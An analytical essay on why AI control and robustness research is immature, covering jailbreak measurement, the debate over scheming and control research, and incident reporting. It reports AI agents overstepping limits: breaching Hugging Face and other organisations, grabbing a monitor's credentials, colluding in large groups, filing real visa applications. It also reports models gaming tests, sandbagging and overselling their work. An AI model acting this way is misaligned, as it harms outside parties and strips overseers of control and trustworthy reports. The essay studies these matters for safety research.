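The shortage of capable agents was an obstacle to research on hostile agents. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, says that models could then complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. A researcher studying sabotage on such tasks in 2023 would mostly have seen agents fail to complete them. Companies only began to deploy agents widely in 2025.

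That obstacle has gone, but the speed of the change creates another. The December release estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems can complete alone was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, the Institute's "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" put the doubling time on a related measure at about four months. If a control experiment takes a year from design to publication, agents can handle tasks 2.8 times as long by the time it is published at the slower rate, and eight times as long at the faster rate.

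### Models and data that outsiders can't reach

Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and the Singapore Consensus notes that they do so without external oversight. Outsiders can't easily build their own because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

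Even official testers depend on the companies' goodwill. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a Financial Times report from September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. The government replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion column in the New Indian Express, says the institute's testing periods before a release have reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. If testers run trials at a constant rate, they complete a seventh as many in the shorter period, so by the 3/n rule a test with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate that is seven times as high.

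Limited access to the leading models probably explains only part of the field's immaturity. Researchers can download and modify open-weight models, which the Singapore Consensus estimates to be 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models on common benchmarks. Most laboratory experiments on monitors could therefore go ahead with only a modest delay. Companies' own researchers have full access to the best models, and they have not solved the problem either. According to LBC, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

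Data on real use are harder to replace. Only Anthropic could measure how often its newest filter refused requests in live traffic, and OpenAI learned of new kinds of failure in its long-running model by using the model internally. An outsider with an open-weight model can study how a monitor might fail, but not how often monitors fail in a large company.

Access may become a problem inside the companies too. Developers increasingly use AI to run safety evaluations and oversee other AI systems. The Singapore Consensus warns that this makes it harder for the companies to tell whether their oversight works.

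### No agreed measure of success

Robustness researchers lost much of their ability to measure progress when they moved from images to language models, according to *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). This position paper, by two researchers at Anthropic, including Carlini, and two at ETH Zurich, argues that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

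| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What is a failure? | A wrong label | A "harmful" reply, which people may judge differently |
| What may the attacker do? | Change each colour value by up to 8 | Type anything, and in some studies retrain the model |
| How do testers find the worst case? | A program follows the gradient | Skilled people still do better than programs |
| What supports a defence? | A proof for small changes, or training against the worst case | Training on known attacks, and added filters |
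| Who scores the result? | A count of correct labels | Often another language model |
| Can others repeat the test? | Yes, on a fixed public model | Not if the company changes the model without notice |

The problems in the later rows result from the harder definitions in the first two. An attack program needs a precise quantity to maximise, but "harm" is not precisely defined. Free text also sets no limit on the attacker, which a robustness certificate requires. Rando and colleagues list seven such difficulties and check six research areas against them. Six of the seven apply to jailbreaks, six to prompt injections, and all seven to attacks on a model's training data.

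Using a language model as the judge can hide the failures of an output filter based on the same model. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful replies, of which the judge recognises 80. A developer adds a filter based on the judge's model, and it blocks the same 80. The judge also misses the remaining 20, so the developer reports that no attack succeeded when 20 did. A different judge might expose the error, but only if it recognises some of the replies that the first one missed.

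Measuring usefulness is no easier, because benchmarks can miss a loss of quality. The International AI Safety Report cites a study of language models adjusted to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that the field may look worse because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. It has, and attacks on real products matter, but researchers who give up a measurable problem also lose the means of telling whether they are making progress. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a chatbot must simply never explain how to build a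 bomb. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard even to test whether a chatbot will never reveal it.

A third objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept this for typical attacks, but say the worst case has barely improved. Later evidence supports both points. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, the time the UK institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That will discourage many people, but not an expert willing to spend a day on it, and every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some attack. "Not making any progress" is therefore too harsh a description of the products, but close to right about guarantees that they will resist attack.

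The argument applies only partly to control. Many harmful actions by agents, such as making an unauthorised payment or deleting a file, can be defined exactly, and Rando and colleagues accept that testers can often measure directly whether a prompt injection has worked. Control researchers could make more use of this by concentrating on actions that a program can check, although finding the worst case remains hard.

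Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper should say whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. For papers that aim to advance understanding, they recommend small, formal problems. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on those, there is little hope of progress on vaguer ones.

### Opponents adapt, and results expire

A safeguard that withstands current attacks may fail against new ones, as several early image defences and Anthropic's first pair of constitutional classifiers did.

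Broader reassurances can become outdated just as quickly. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated in December 2025 that no model in the Institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The two findings don't contradict each other, since the models and conditions differed, but anyone relying on the December result in July was relying on tests of older models.

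A field can mature even when it faces adaptive opponents who look for weaknesses, as cryptography has. Cryptographers publish a cipher, let everyone attack it for years, and then leave it unchanged while it is in use. Publishing the design does little to weaken the cipher, because its security rests on a secret key.

AI safeguards seldom stay the same long enough to be tested thoroughly, and companies keep many of them partly secret. Rando and colleagues say that complex, opaque layers of defence have clearly protected users from harmful content, but outsiders cannot test these defences rigorously. Test results go out of date partly because attackers learn and partly because companies change the safeguards without outsiders seeing. Publishing a test's date, model version and settings would help with the second problem but not the first.

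In AI control, the model being tested may also be the opponent. The Singapore Consensus reports that loophole-finding by AI systems has become a leading concern among people who write evaluations. This year's model may exploit the scoring to pass a test that exposed last year's model. Successful attacks usually reveal that an attacker has improved, but when a model gets better at passing tests, evaluators see a better score.

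### Does commercial pressure hold safety back?

A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a market failure and describes a similar problem between countries. The rewards for speed are large. The Singapore Consensus reports that revenue from the leading models has grown by more than 400% in a year.

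Public funding is small compared with the cost of the largest training runs. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the UK institute's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's, which implies a UK budget of about $80 million. If training costs keep rising at their recent rate, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion each by 2027, so the UK institute's annual budget would pay for at most 8% of one.

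Companies sometimes slow down despite the pressure to keep going, even though pausing costs them money. In 2026 OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety. But OpenAI had already suffered a public failure, and both companies chose the length of the delay themselves.

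Commercial pressure also favours some kinds of safety work. Doubts about reliability and security hold back sales of agents, which gives companies a reason to make agents that don't delete databases or obey hidden instructions. Companies have much less incentive to build defences against a model that only pretends to cooperate, because customers would see no difference until something went badly wrong. Commercial pressure therefore better explains why the field has developed unevenly than why it is immature overall.

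Companies also don't use some of what researchers already know. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability. For example, it describes the science of protecting children from AI-made abuse images as comparatively mature. The main gaps there are common standards, adoption, and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. More research alone would not close the gaps in standards and adoption.

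### Who noticed the breaches of 2026?

The incidents of 2026 show how control works in practice. Noticing a breach is a basic requirement, since nobody can stop, reverse or learn from a breach they don't know about. The table covers incidents in which AI agents reached systems they had no permission to use.

| Incident | Who noticed or disclosed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training run, before the July attack | OpenAI noticed when a server crashed | Apparently weeks |
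| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | The government received a report on 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 5 days from the start to disclosure, 9 to the source |
| Three organisations, in Anthropic tests dating back to April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Up to three or four months |
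| Three companies, in Google experiments | Google | Unclear |

The first row is based on the New Indian Express column. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's first three cases in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", and Reuters reported a fourth in September. Homeland Security News Wire also counts four cases for Anthropic, and three for Google's Gemini.

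OpenAI identified the source of the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended. A monitor that works this slowly can help investigators, but it can't prevent the harm. The New Indian Express also reports that, some days after the attack, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor it. If so, a single breach threatened both the system and its monitor, a case of common-cause failure.

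The delays in the table measure different things. The 84 days at Medicare end when the government heard about the incident, but somebody else may have known much earlier. Anthropic may likewise have found its breaches well before it disclosed them. The table also omits unnoticed incidents, so it can't show what share of breaches companies detect. Homeland Security News Wire cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. Calculating a failure rate from that number would require knowing how serious the incidents are and how many tasks the agents performed.

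OpenAI says the agents in the Hugging Face attack were research systems running with reduced safeguards. Testers often reduce safeguards to find out what a model can do without them. The attack is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards in a released product, but stronger evidence about how the company contained a system it had deliberately made less safe, which is when outer barriers matter most.

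SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary from the security industry, treats these failures largely as failures of practice rather than science. It recommends enforcing permissions outside the model and testing the whole system, including what happens when an agent's task is blocked. Both ideas are familiar to security engineers. The Singapore Consensus came out in July, before most of these breaches became public, so its remark about preventable incidents cannot be read as a judgment on them. Still, tighter permissions would probably have limited the damage in at least some cases.

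Other parts of the July attack are newer. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports from METR's investigation that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time can't show what such a group will do. The Singapore Consensus describes managing many interacting agents as a subject of continuing research, unlike some principles for single agents, which are better established.

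Detecting a loss of control seems to require research as well as care. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies locked systems down quickly after the summer's breaches, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities. The delays in the table fit this view, though careless monitoring could produce similar ones.

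Shutdown is the least excusable gap. After the breach, OpenAI told lawmakers that it was developing automated shutdown capabilities, according to a Reuters report cited by SC Media. Theorists have studied off-switches and machines that resist them for years, but a company first needs a switch that works on a large group of agents. Homeland Security News Wire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they have lost access and stopped all activity. An organisation can run this drill without an agreed theory of what the agents are trying to do.

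## Is control research worth expanding?

Several researchers who take the dangers of AI seriously think control research is immature but already has about as many people as it should, because they expect other work to reduce those dangers more. Much of the dispute concerns scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and deliberately deceives the people overseeing it.

### Wentworth's argument

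Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, divides the future into two stages. In the first, companies build "early transformative AI", which is roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research. In the second, they build superintelligence. His argument has four premises:

1. Control research deals only with deliberate subversion by early transformative AI.
2. Most of the danger comes from superintelligence, which will probably kill or disempower everyone unless somebody first works out how to align it.
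3. Early AI matters mainly because companies will use it for that alignment work, and the work is more likely to fail through "slop" (output that looks good but is wrong) than through sabotage.
4. Methods of controlling early AI won't carry over to much stronger systems.

He concludes that control research has little effect on total risk. He accepts that early AI might have a 2% to 20% chance of scheming successfully, but thinks most of the danger comes from other sources.

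Slop is a serious problem because researchers can't safely test an alignment method by building a superintelligence to see what happens, so they have to judge the method by argument. If they ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, they may just get arguments that sound good, which are easier to find than a real solution. Even proof that the AI wasn't scheming wouldn't show that the method works, since an honest assistant can be wrong.

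Wentworth illustrates why methods might not carry over by imagining a model whose written reasoning has grown to resemble the records of a whole society. No person could read it all. Some of it would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole was harmless, and the text would be a poor guide to the system's effects, just as a charity can talk constantly about poverty without reducing it.

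Control researchers have provided some support for the worry about slop. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes AIs that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on tasks that are large or hard to check. It draws on one researcher's experience and doesn't measure how often this happens.

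The first premise is weaker. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood replied that control also includes getting useful research out of a scheming model, but that the field had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was technically simpler. In June 2026 Anthropic described a framework for testing training methods against models that deliberately underperform on alignment research, so that focus has begun to change. But honest slop remains outside control as Shlegeris defines it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* first considers the difficulty of evaluating an AI's research and then the possibility that the AI is also scheming, and a developer would have to solve both problems.

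Shlegeris thought the argument described control's limits fairly, but didn't think it justified giving control less than about 20% of safety research. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither he nor Shlegeris had really argued against the other's central belief. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

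### What the two stages imply

One reader of Wentworth's post put numbers on his model. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% in the first stage and 99% in the second, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The reader assumed that spending a billion dollars on control would cut the first risk to 5%, raising survival to 0.95%, and that spending the same sum on alignment would cut the second to 98%, raising survival to 1.8%.

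The reader concluded that both were worth paying for. But with only one billion dollars to spend, alignment adds 18 times as much as control, which supports Wentworth's ranking. The result depends heavily on how dangerous the second stage is. The table keeps the 10% first-stage risk and the reader's rule that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving a stage.

| Risk in second stage | Survival with no extra spending | With $1 billion for control | With $1 billion for alignment |
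|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 85% | 85% |

In this model, someone who thinks the two stages are equally dangerous has no reason to prefer alignment. The model also leaves out alignment research done by controlled AIs, the main benefit that supporters of control hope for. In the top row, control would match alignment if that research raised the chance of surviving the second stage from 1% to about 1.9%.

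It is uncertain whether using controlled AIs would help alignment research catch up. Commenters on Wentworth's post objected that companies would use the same AIs to build superintelligence sooner. Others answered that scheming AIs would be more likely to sabotage safety research than capability research, so preventing sabotage would help safety most. Poor work is easier to notice in capability research, which has clearer measures of success. But an early AI might fear its successors, which would give it a reason to do good alignment work.

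### The value of one more researcher

In *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed*, Harris expects that training on long tasks will eventually produce models that seek power. Harris still argued in July 2026 that an extra researcher would do more good in alignment than in control.

The argument uses the idea of a control window, the range of AI capability in which control research prevents a misaligned AI from taking over when it otherwise would. Control is valuable to the extent that AIs do useful alignment work within this window. Harris illustrates the window with an invented scale on which an AI needs 200 points to take over despite ordinary safeguards and 225 once basic control measures are added. Raising the threshold further means containing an even more capable AI. Alignment researchers also face harder problems as models improve, but they work on training data and algorithms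 rather than against an AI that plans ways to defeat them. Harris therefore expects the equivalent window for alignment to be wider and to reach more capable systems.

Harris would like about eight people working on alignment for each one working on control. The current ratio is roughly 180 to 40, or 4.5 to one. The extra alignment researchers would come from other areas such as interpretability, not from control. Harris based the eight-to-one ratio on judgment rather than a formula, and doesn't think being off by a factor of two would be a serious mistake.

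One objection commenters raised to the comparison was that an AI too weak to take over could still sabotage alignment research or run unmonitored copies of itself, so control may matter well before Harris's window begins. This objection is strong because damage at that stage could make every later model more dangerous. Another commenter preferred three or four alignment researchers for each control researcher, partly because companies already have commercial reasons to improve the alignment of near-term models. Harris agreed that this matters for people outside the companies, and would recommend a ratio of only about four or five to one there if companies employed 16 alignment researchers for each control researcher.

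A third objection was that alignment also has to work against something difficult, the training process. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be the behaviour researchers want, and this directly affects the property they are trying to instil. The commenter would rather deal with a scheming model than with the training process.

### What control-style testing offers

Control researchers can begin before anyone knows how to align a model. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Xu compares an AI developer with a hedge fund worried about employees stealing its trading strategies. A fund that hired carefully and treated its staff well, but let them take the strategies home on a USB stick, would look foolish to its rivals. Xu worked mainly on the Alignment Research Center's alignment agenda, so he was arguing for a field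 other than his main one. He guessed that his readers should split about evenly between alignment and control.

Xu argues that control is easier to make progress on because security experts know a lot about insider threats. Researchers can also assume that a model is hostile and test their defences without first settling what deception is or how likely it is. He expects this to make successful control methods easier to justify to sceptical outsiders.

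A commenter on Harris's argument thought the most fruitful interpretability work had similarly tested techniques on models with deliberately created problems. Harris agreed about interpretability but not about alignment research generally, and thought the example showed more about the techniques than about control. Even so, testing on such models gives researchers a known answer to look for, as in the exercise with a planted fault that Amodei described. Headcounts by field don't measure this benefit of control research.

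Harris doubts that control tests are as informative as they seem. A future model may use strategies that no test team considered, and it may work in different software or learn in different ways. Supporters reply that companies can repeat the tests on the actual model and setting when the danger arises. Much of today's research would then still be useful preparation, even if its results were out of date.

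### Leike's limit on the claim

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, separates two uses of control in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*. He accepts control as an extra safeguard in case a model is less aligned than its developers think, and regards monitors as cheap with almost no downside. He is doubtful about using control to let developers use a model they know is not aligned well enough to trust.

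His main reason is elicitation, the problem of getting a model to show everything it can do. A test team has to estimate whether the model could defeat the safeguards, though it doesn't have to make the model do so. If the team underestimates the model's ability, the safeguards may protect far less than the developer believes. Tasks such as sabotaging research are especially hard to assess because nobody can list every form the sabotage might take.

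The doubt doesn't automatically favour alignment, because developers also need to know whether a model that behaves well is aligned or only appears to be. Testing that may be even harder than testing a safeguard, because an attempt to get past a safeguard often has a clear outcome. Leike would reply that alignment offers a lasting solution, whereas control may not scale to superhuman models. He also wrote that control added little value at the time because misalignment did not yet pose much risk, but the breaches of 2026 have weakened that judgment.

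### Could control make things worse?

Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, thinks control might prevent the incidents that would persuade people to act. He expects existing institutions to stop most weak AIs that escape, so the incidents would be frightening but survivable warnings. A company that stopped the same AI internally might announce only that its safety systems had worked as designed. In the comments, he compares control to a dam that holds back small floods and encourages people to build beside the river, but fails in a large flood.

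A reply to Kulveit argues that most dangerous actions inside a company would produce no public warning. If an AI secretly sabotages research or runs an unmonitored copy of itself, the company either catches it or learns nothing. Escape is the main exception, though an escaped AI may be able to hide. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face breach suggests that Kulveit is right about the effect of visible failures, but the reply is more convincing about failures the public would not see. If companies publicly reported the attempts they stop, they would also supply some of the evidence he wants without letting the attempts succeed.

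Harris also raises the concern that treating models as enemies could add examples of that relationship to the training data of later models, which might then adopt the role of an untrusted adversary. Harris doesn't find this convincing enough to abandon control. One commenter replied that a model so easily influenced would have other problems, and that developers could reduce the risk by being honest with models about why they use safeguards. I know of no experiment in these exchanges that settles the question, so the concern is a better reason to study the effect than to stop control work.

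### Which facts would change the answer?

Part of the disagreement is about how long control will keep working. In the discussion under Xu's post, a control researcher described three levels of AI: systems about as clever as ordinary software engineers that speed up research tenfold, systems that outperform top scientists almost everywhere, and systems slightly more intelligent than any person. The researcher expected control to be failing by the third level unless it proved easy or developers did it very well. Even supporters of control see it as temporary, so the dispute is over how much useful work can happen before it fails.

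Wentworth and Harris also disagree more than their conclusions suggest. Wentworth thinks simple measures, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may be enough to keep early scheming from being the main obstacle. Harris thinks models able to take over will be very hard to contain. A test showing that simple monitors work well would support Wentworth's view that control is a low priority but weaken Harris's reason for expecting a narrow window.

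Some of these questions are open to experiment:

| Question | Result that would favour more control research | Result that would favour less |
|---|---|---|
| How soon does control stop working? | Defences keep resisting skilled test teams as models improve | Each new model defeats them with less effort |
| Do the methods carry over? | A defence works unchanged on several later models | Routine changes in training or software break it |
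| What spoils research done by AI? | Models underperform selectively on safety tasks | Honest errors that reviewers miss explain most failures |
| Does training on long tasks create dangerous aims? | Models begin to seek power while monitors can still catch them | They remain cooperative as the tasks get longer |

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* estimates a 1–5% chance that initial training on text alone produces a coherently misaligned model, down from an earlier 5–10%. It treats training on long tasks, which may reward acquiring power and resources, as a more important concern. Evidence that such training changed models' aims would strengthen the case for control but also make alignment more urgent.

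### Dividing scarce researchers

People who agree on these facts could still disagree about which field the next researcher should join, because that also depends on how many good ideas remain in each field, what companies will do anyway, and what the researcher is good at. Harris guesses that control will run out of promising ideas about twice as quickly as alignment, which is a reason not to expand control research rapidly, but not a reason to leave its gaps unfilled.

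The proposed ratios would have larger practical effects than the arguments' titles suggest. If only the 220 people in Harris's estimate were available, Harris's ratio of eight to one would leave about 24 of them working on control. Three or four to one would leave 44 to 55, and Xu's even split would leave 110. Only Harris's ratio would put fewer people on control than the 40 who work on it now, and Harris doesn't propose moving any of them to other work.

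A modest expansion therefore seems easier to defend than either a cut or an even split. It would be most useful for problems that the critics' objections leave open, such as detecting sabotage in research that is hard to check and testing whether defences survive a change of model. Interest has already grown. *ControlConf 2026* reports that 200 people attended the field's second annual conference and that leading companies are putting control into practice. As companies do this, outside researchers will contribute most by testing the companies' defences independently.

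## What would a developed field require?

To become a mature field, control would need not just more researchers but ways to compare results, learn from accidents and make companies act on what researchers find. Older fields that deal with dangerous failures took decades to develop such ways of working, often after a disaster.

### Three practices from older fields

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. Their airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the US aviation regulator created a channel for such warnings, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and had NASA run it because pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency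 that could punish them. NASA removes the names from reports, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident down into a chain of events and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every ten years, its emergency generators all fail in one of every 1,000 such outages, and the staff then fail to restore power in time in one of every ten of those cases. This chain would damage the reactor's core once every 100,000 years. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the chains they can think of and compare the total with a benchmark, which in the United States is one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation.

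Ranking the chains of failures that could cause an accident can be as useful as estimating the total risk. The first large study of nuclear reactor risk, in 1975, found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators most. Four years later, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

Cryptographers choose ciphers through open competitions. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for a new standard cipher. It published 15 designs, let rival teams attack them, and chose a Belgian one in 2000. SIKE, a candidate in a later NIST competition for methods that quantum computers can't break, survived more than four years of public scrutiny. Then, in 2022, two researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. The competition was still running,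 so SIKE had not become a standard.

These practices rely on other people, such as inspectors who can enter a plant and regulators who can close it. Together, the practices suggest six requirements for AI control and robustness.

| Requirement | Example from an older field |
|---|---|
| Agreed measures | Damaged cores per year of reactor operation |
| A shared record of incidents | NASA's confidential reports from pilots |
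| Independent testers with real access | Government inspectors based at each US nuclear plant |
| Standards that a product can fail | Competitions that eliminate broken ciphers |
| Trained engineers with steady funding | Reactor operators who must pass a licensing exam |
| Authority to stop a system | The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 |

### Agreed measures

Nobody can say how often AI agents exceeded their instructions in 2026. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. The writer's own tally is probably over 80, and Axios reported that companies were investigating tens of thousands. These figures differ more than a hundredfold, partly because there is no agreed threshold for what to count.

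The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA have begun to define control incidents in voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

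In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) applies the definition to a case Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Nobody had hacked the model or the website, so a conventional count of cyberattacks would have missed the case.

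The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs, for example through a prompt injection. This helps researchers who want to know what models do on their own, but engineers would need a record that also includes attacks, since the same over-broad access token can cause harm in both cases.

The field still lacks a common severity scale for incidents and a public count of the tasks agents perform. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set up severity scores for incidents, but leave common scores to future work. Nuclear regulators already have an international scale from 0 to 7, on which each step is about ten times as severe as the last. A task count would let researchers calculate incident rates, as airlines do when they count accidents per million flights. Thirty control incidents in a million agent tasks would be a far higher rate than 30 in a billion, but outsiders don't know how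 many tasks the companies' agents perform.

Tests of models are slightly further along. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that evaluates models' performance on sequestered data, which developers can't use for training. Control research would need similar hidden tests for monitors and shutdown systems.

### A shared record of incidents

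Near-misses are useful mainly because there are so many of them. Suppose an industry has 300 near-misses and three accidents a year, and a new safeguard halves both rates. A fall from 300 near-misses to about 150 could hardly be chance, but a fall from three accidents to one could be, because even without the safeguard about one year in five would have one accident or none.

Near-misses also provide numbers for the kind of risk calculation used in the nuclear industry. Suppose a company's agents try to leave their test environment 40 times a year, the outer barrier fails on one attempt in 50, and a monitor misses one escape in ten. If those failures are independent, an unnoticed escape should happen about once every 12 years. But if the company had recorded only a hundredth of the attempts, there would actually be 4,000 attempts and eight unnoticed escapes a year.

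The American guidance includes only a voluntary request that companies share near-misses. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump created on 4 October 2026, has been firmer about incidents. It called reporting and fixing them a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. The report mentions no way to check compliance and no penalty.

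At its first meeting, the task force told Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to set up a way of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due by about 1 February 2027.

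The EU and California already require some AI developers to report incidents, though mostly those involving severe harm. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the 20 visa applications would probably not qualify. Neither law requires companies to report near-misses.

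California's deadline also starts only when a company discovers the incident. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, according to the company's account, cited by TechRadar. Under a 15-day rule that starts at discovery, a company could report such an incident 87 days after it happened and still be on time. A reporting duty therefore does little for the people affected unless companies also have to look for incidents.

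Companies have legal reasons to say as little as possible about failures. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article for companies and their lawyers, advises having lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This is sensible for each company, but it could leave little information in the shared record. GovAI, a research group that Hoefer cites, recommends extending reporting schemes to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

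NASA's solution would be hard to copy. Removing a pilot's name works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable agents. Even without a name, people would soon have worked out which company had lost control of 1,200 agents. It may be better to limit how courts and regulators can use a prompt, honest report, while leaving the company liable for the harm itself. According to UA.News, the Super Intelligence Force has discussed something similar for banks, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure. But the existing US law that protects the sharing of information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

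### Independent testers with real access

The US nuclear regulator bases its own inspectors at each plant. They can go where they need to, and the regulator moves them after some years so that they don't become too close to the staff.

The closest equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluator. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors partly fulfil that promise, but OpenAI can decline to renew Apollo's four-month stay, whereas a nuclear plant has no such power over its inspectors.

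The leading companies also promised outside audits in an accord they signed with Trump in September. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from early December, they have now committed to hiring the auditors and setting up internal monitoring teams by the end of the year. An independent committee to judge whether they are keeping to the accord should meet by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary. Illinois will require audits by law, but not until 2028.

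Britain has a well-funded public tester, but it has no guaranteed access to companies' models. 10 Downing Street says the latest Budget put £500 million into a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It describes independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute as an offer to companies, so they can still refuse.

Cryptographers who attack a proposed cipher have its complete design. To learn as much about an AI system, testers would need access to the monitors, the logs, the unfavorable results of internal tests, and the model with its safeguards switched off. They would also have to be free to choose their own questions and publish the answers.

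### Standards that a product can fail

A useful standard specifies a test and a pass mark, and someone other than the seller decides whether the product has passed. The October guidance mostly describes good conduct instead. For example, it recommends least privilege, but almost any company can claim to follow it.

Some of the practices could become tests. National Law Review recommends that, after an incident, a company check that its monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting its agents. The company should also confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. A replay has a clear result, but to turn it into a standard, an outside body would have to specify how many variations to replay and how many misses to allow. The 3/n rule could guide that choice.

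Related models tend to make the same mistakes, a weakness that many companies' own systems share. The guidance also addresses this, recommending that people verify the main facts of an investigation and that companies cross-check the findings with models from outside the family that caused the incident.

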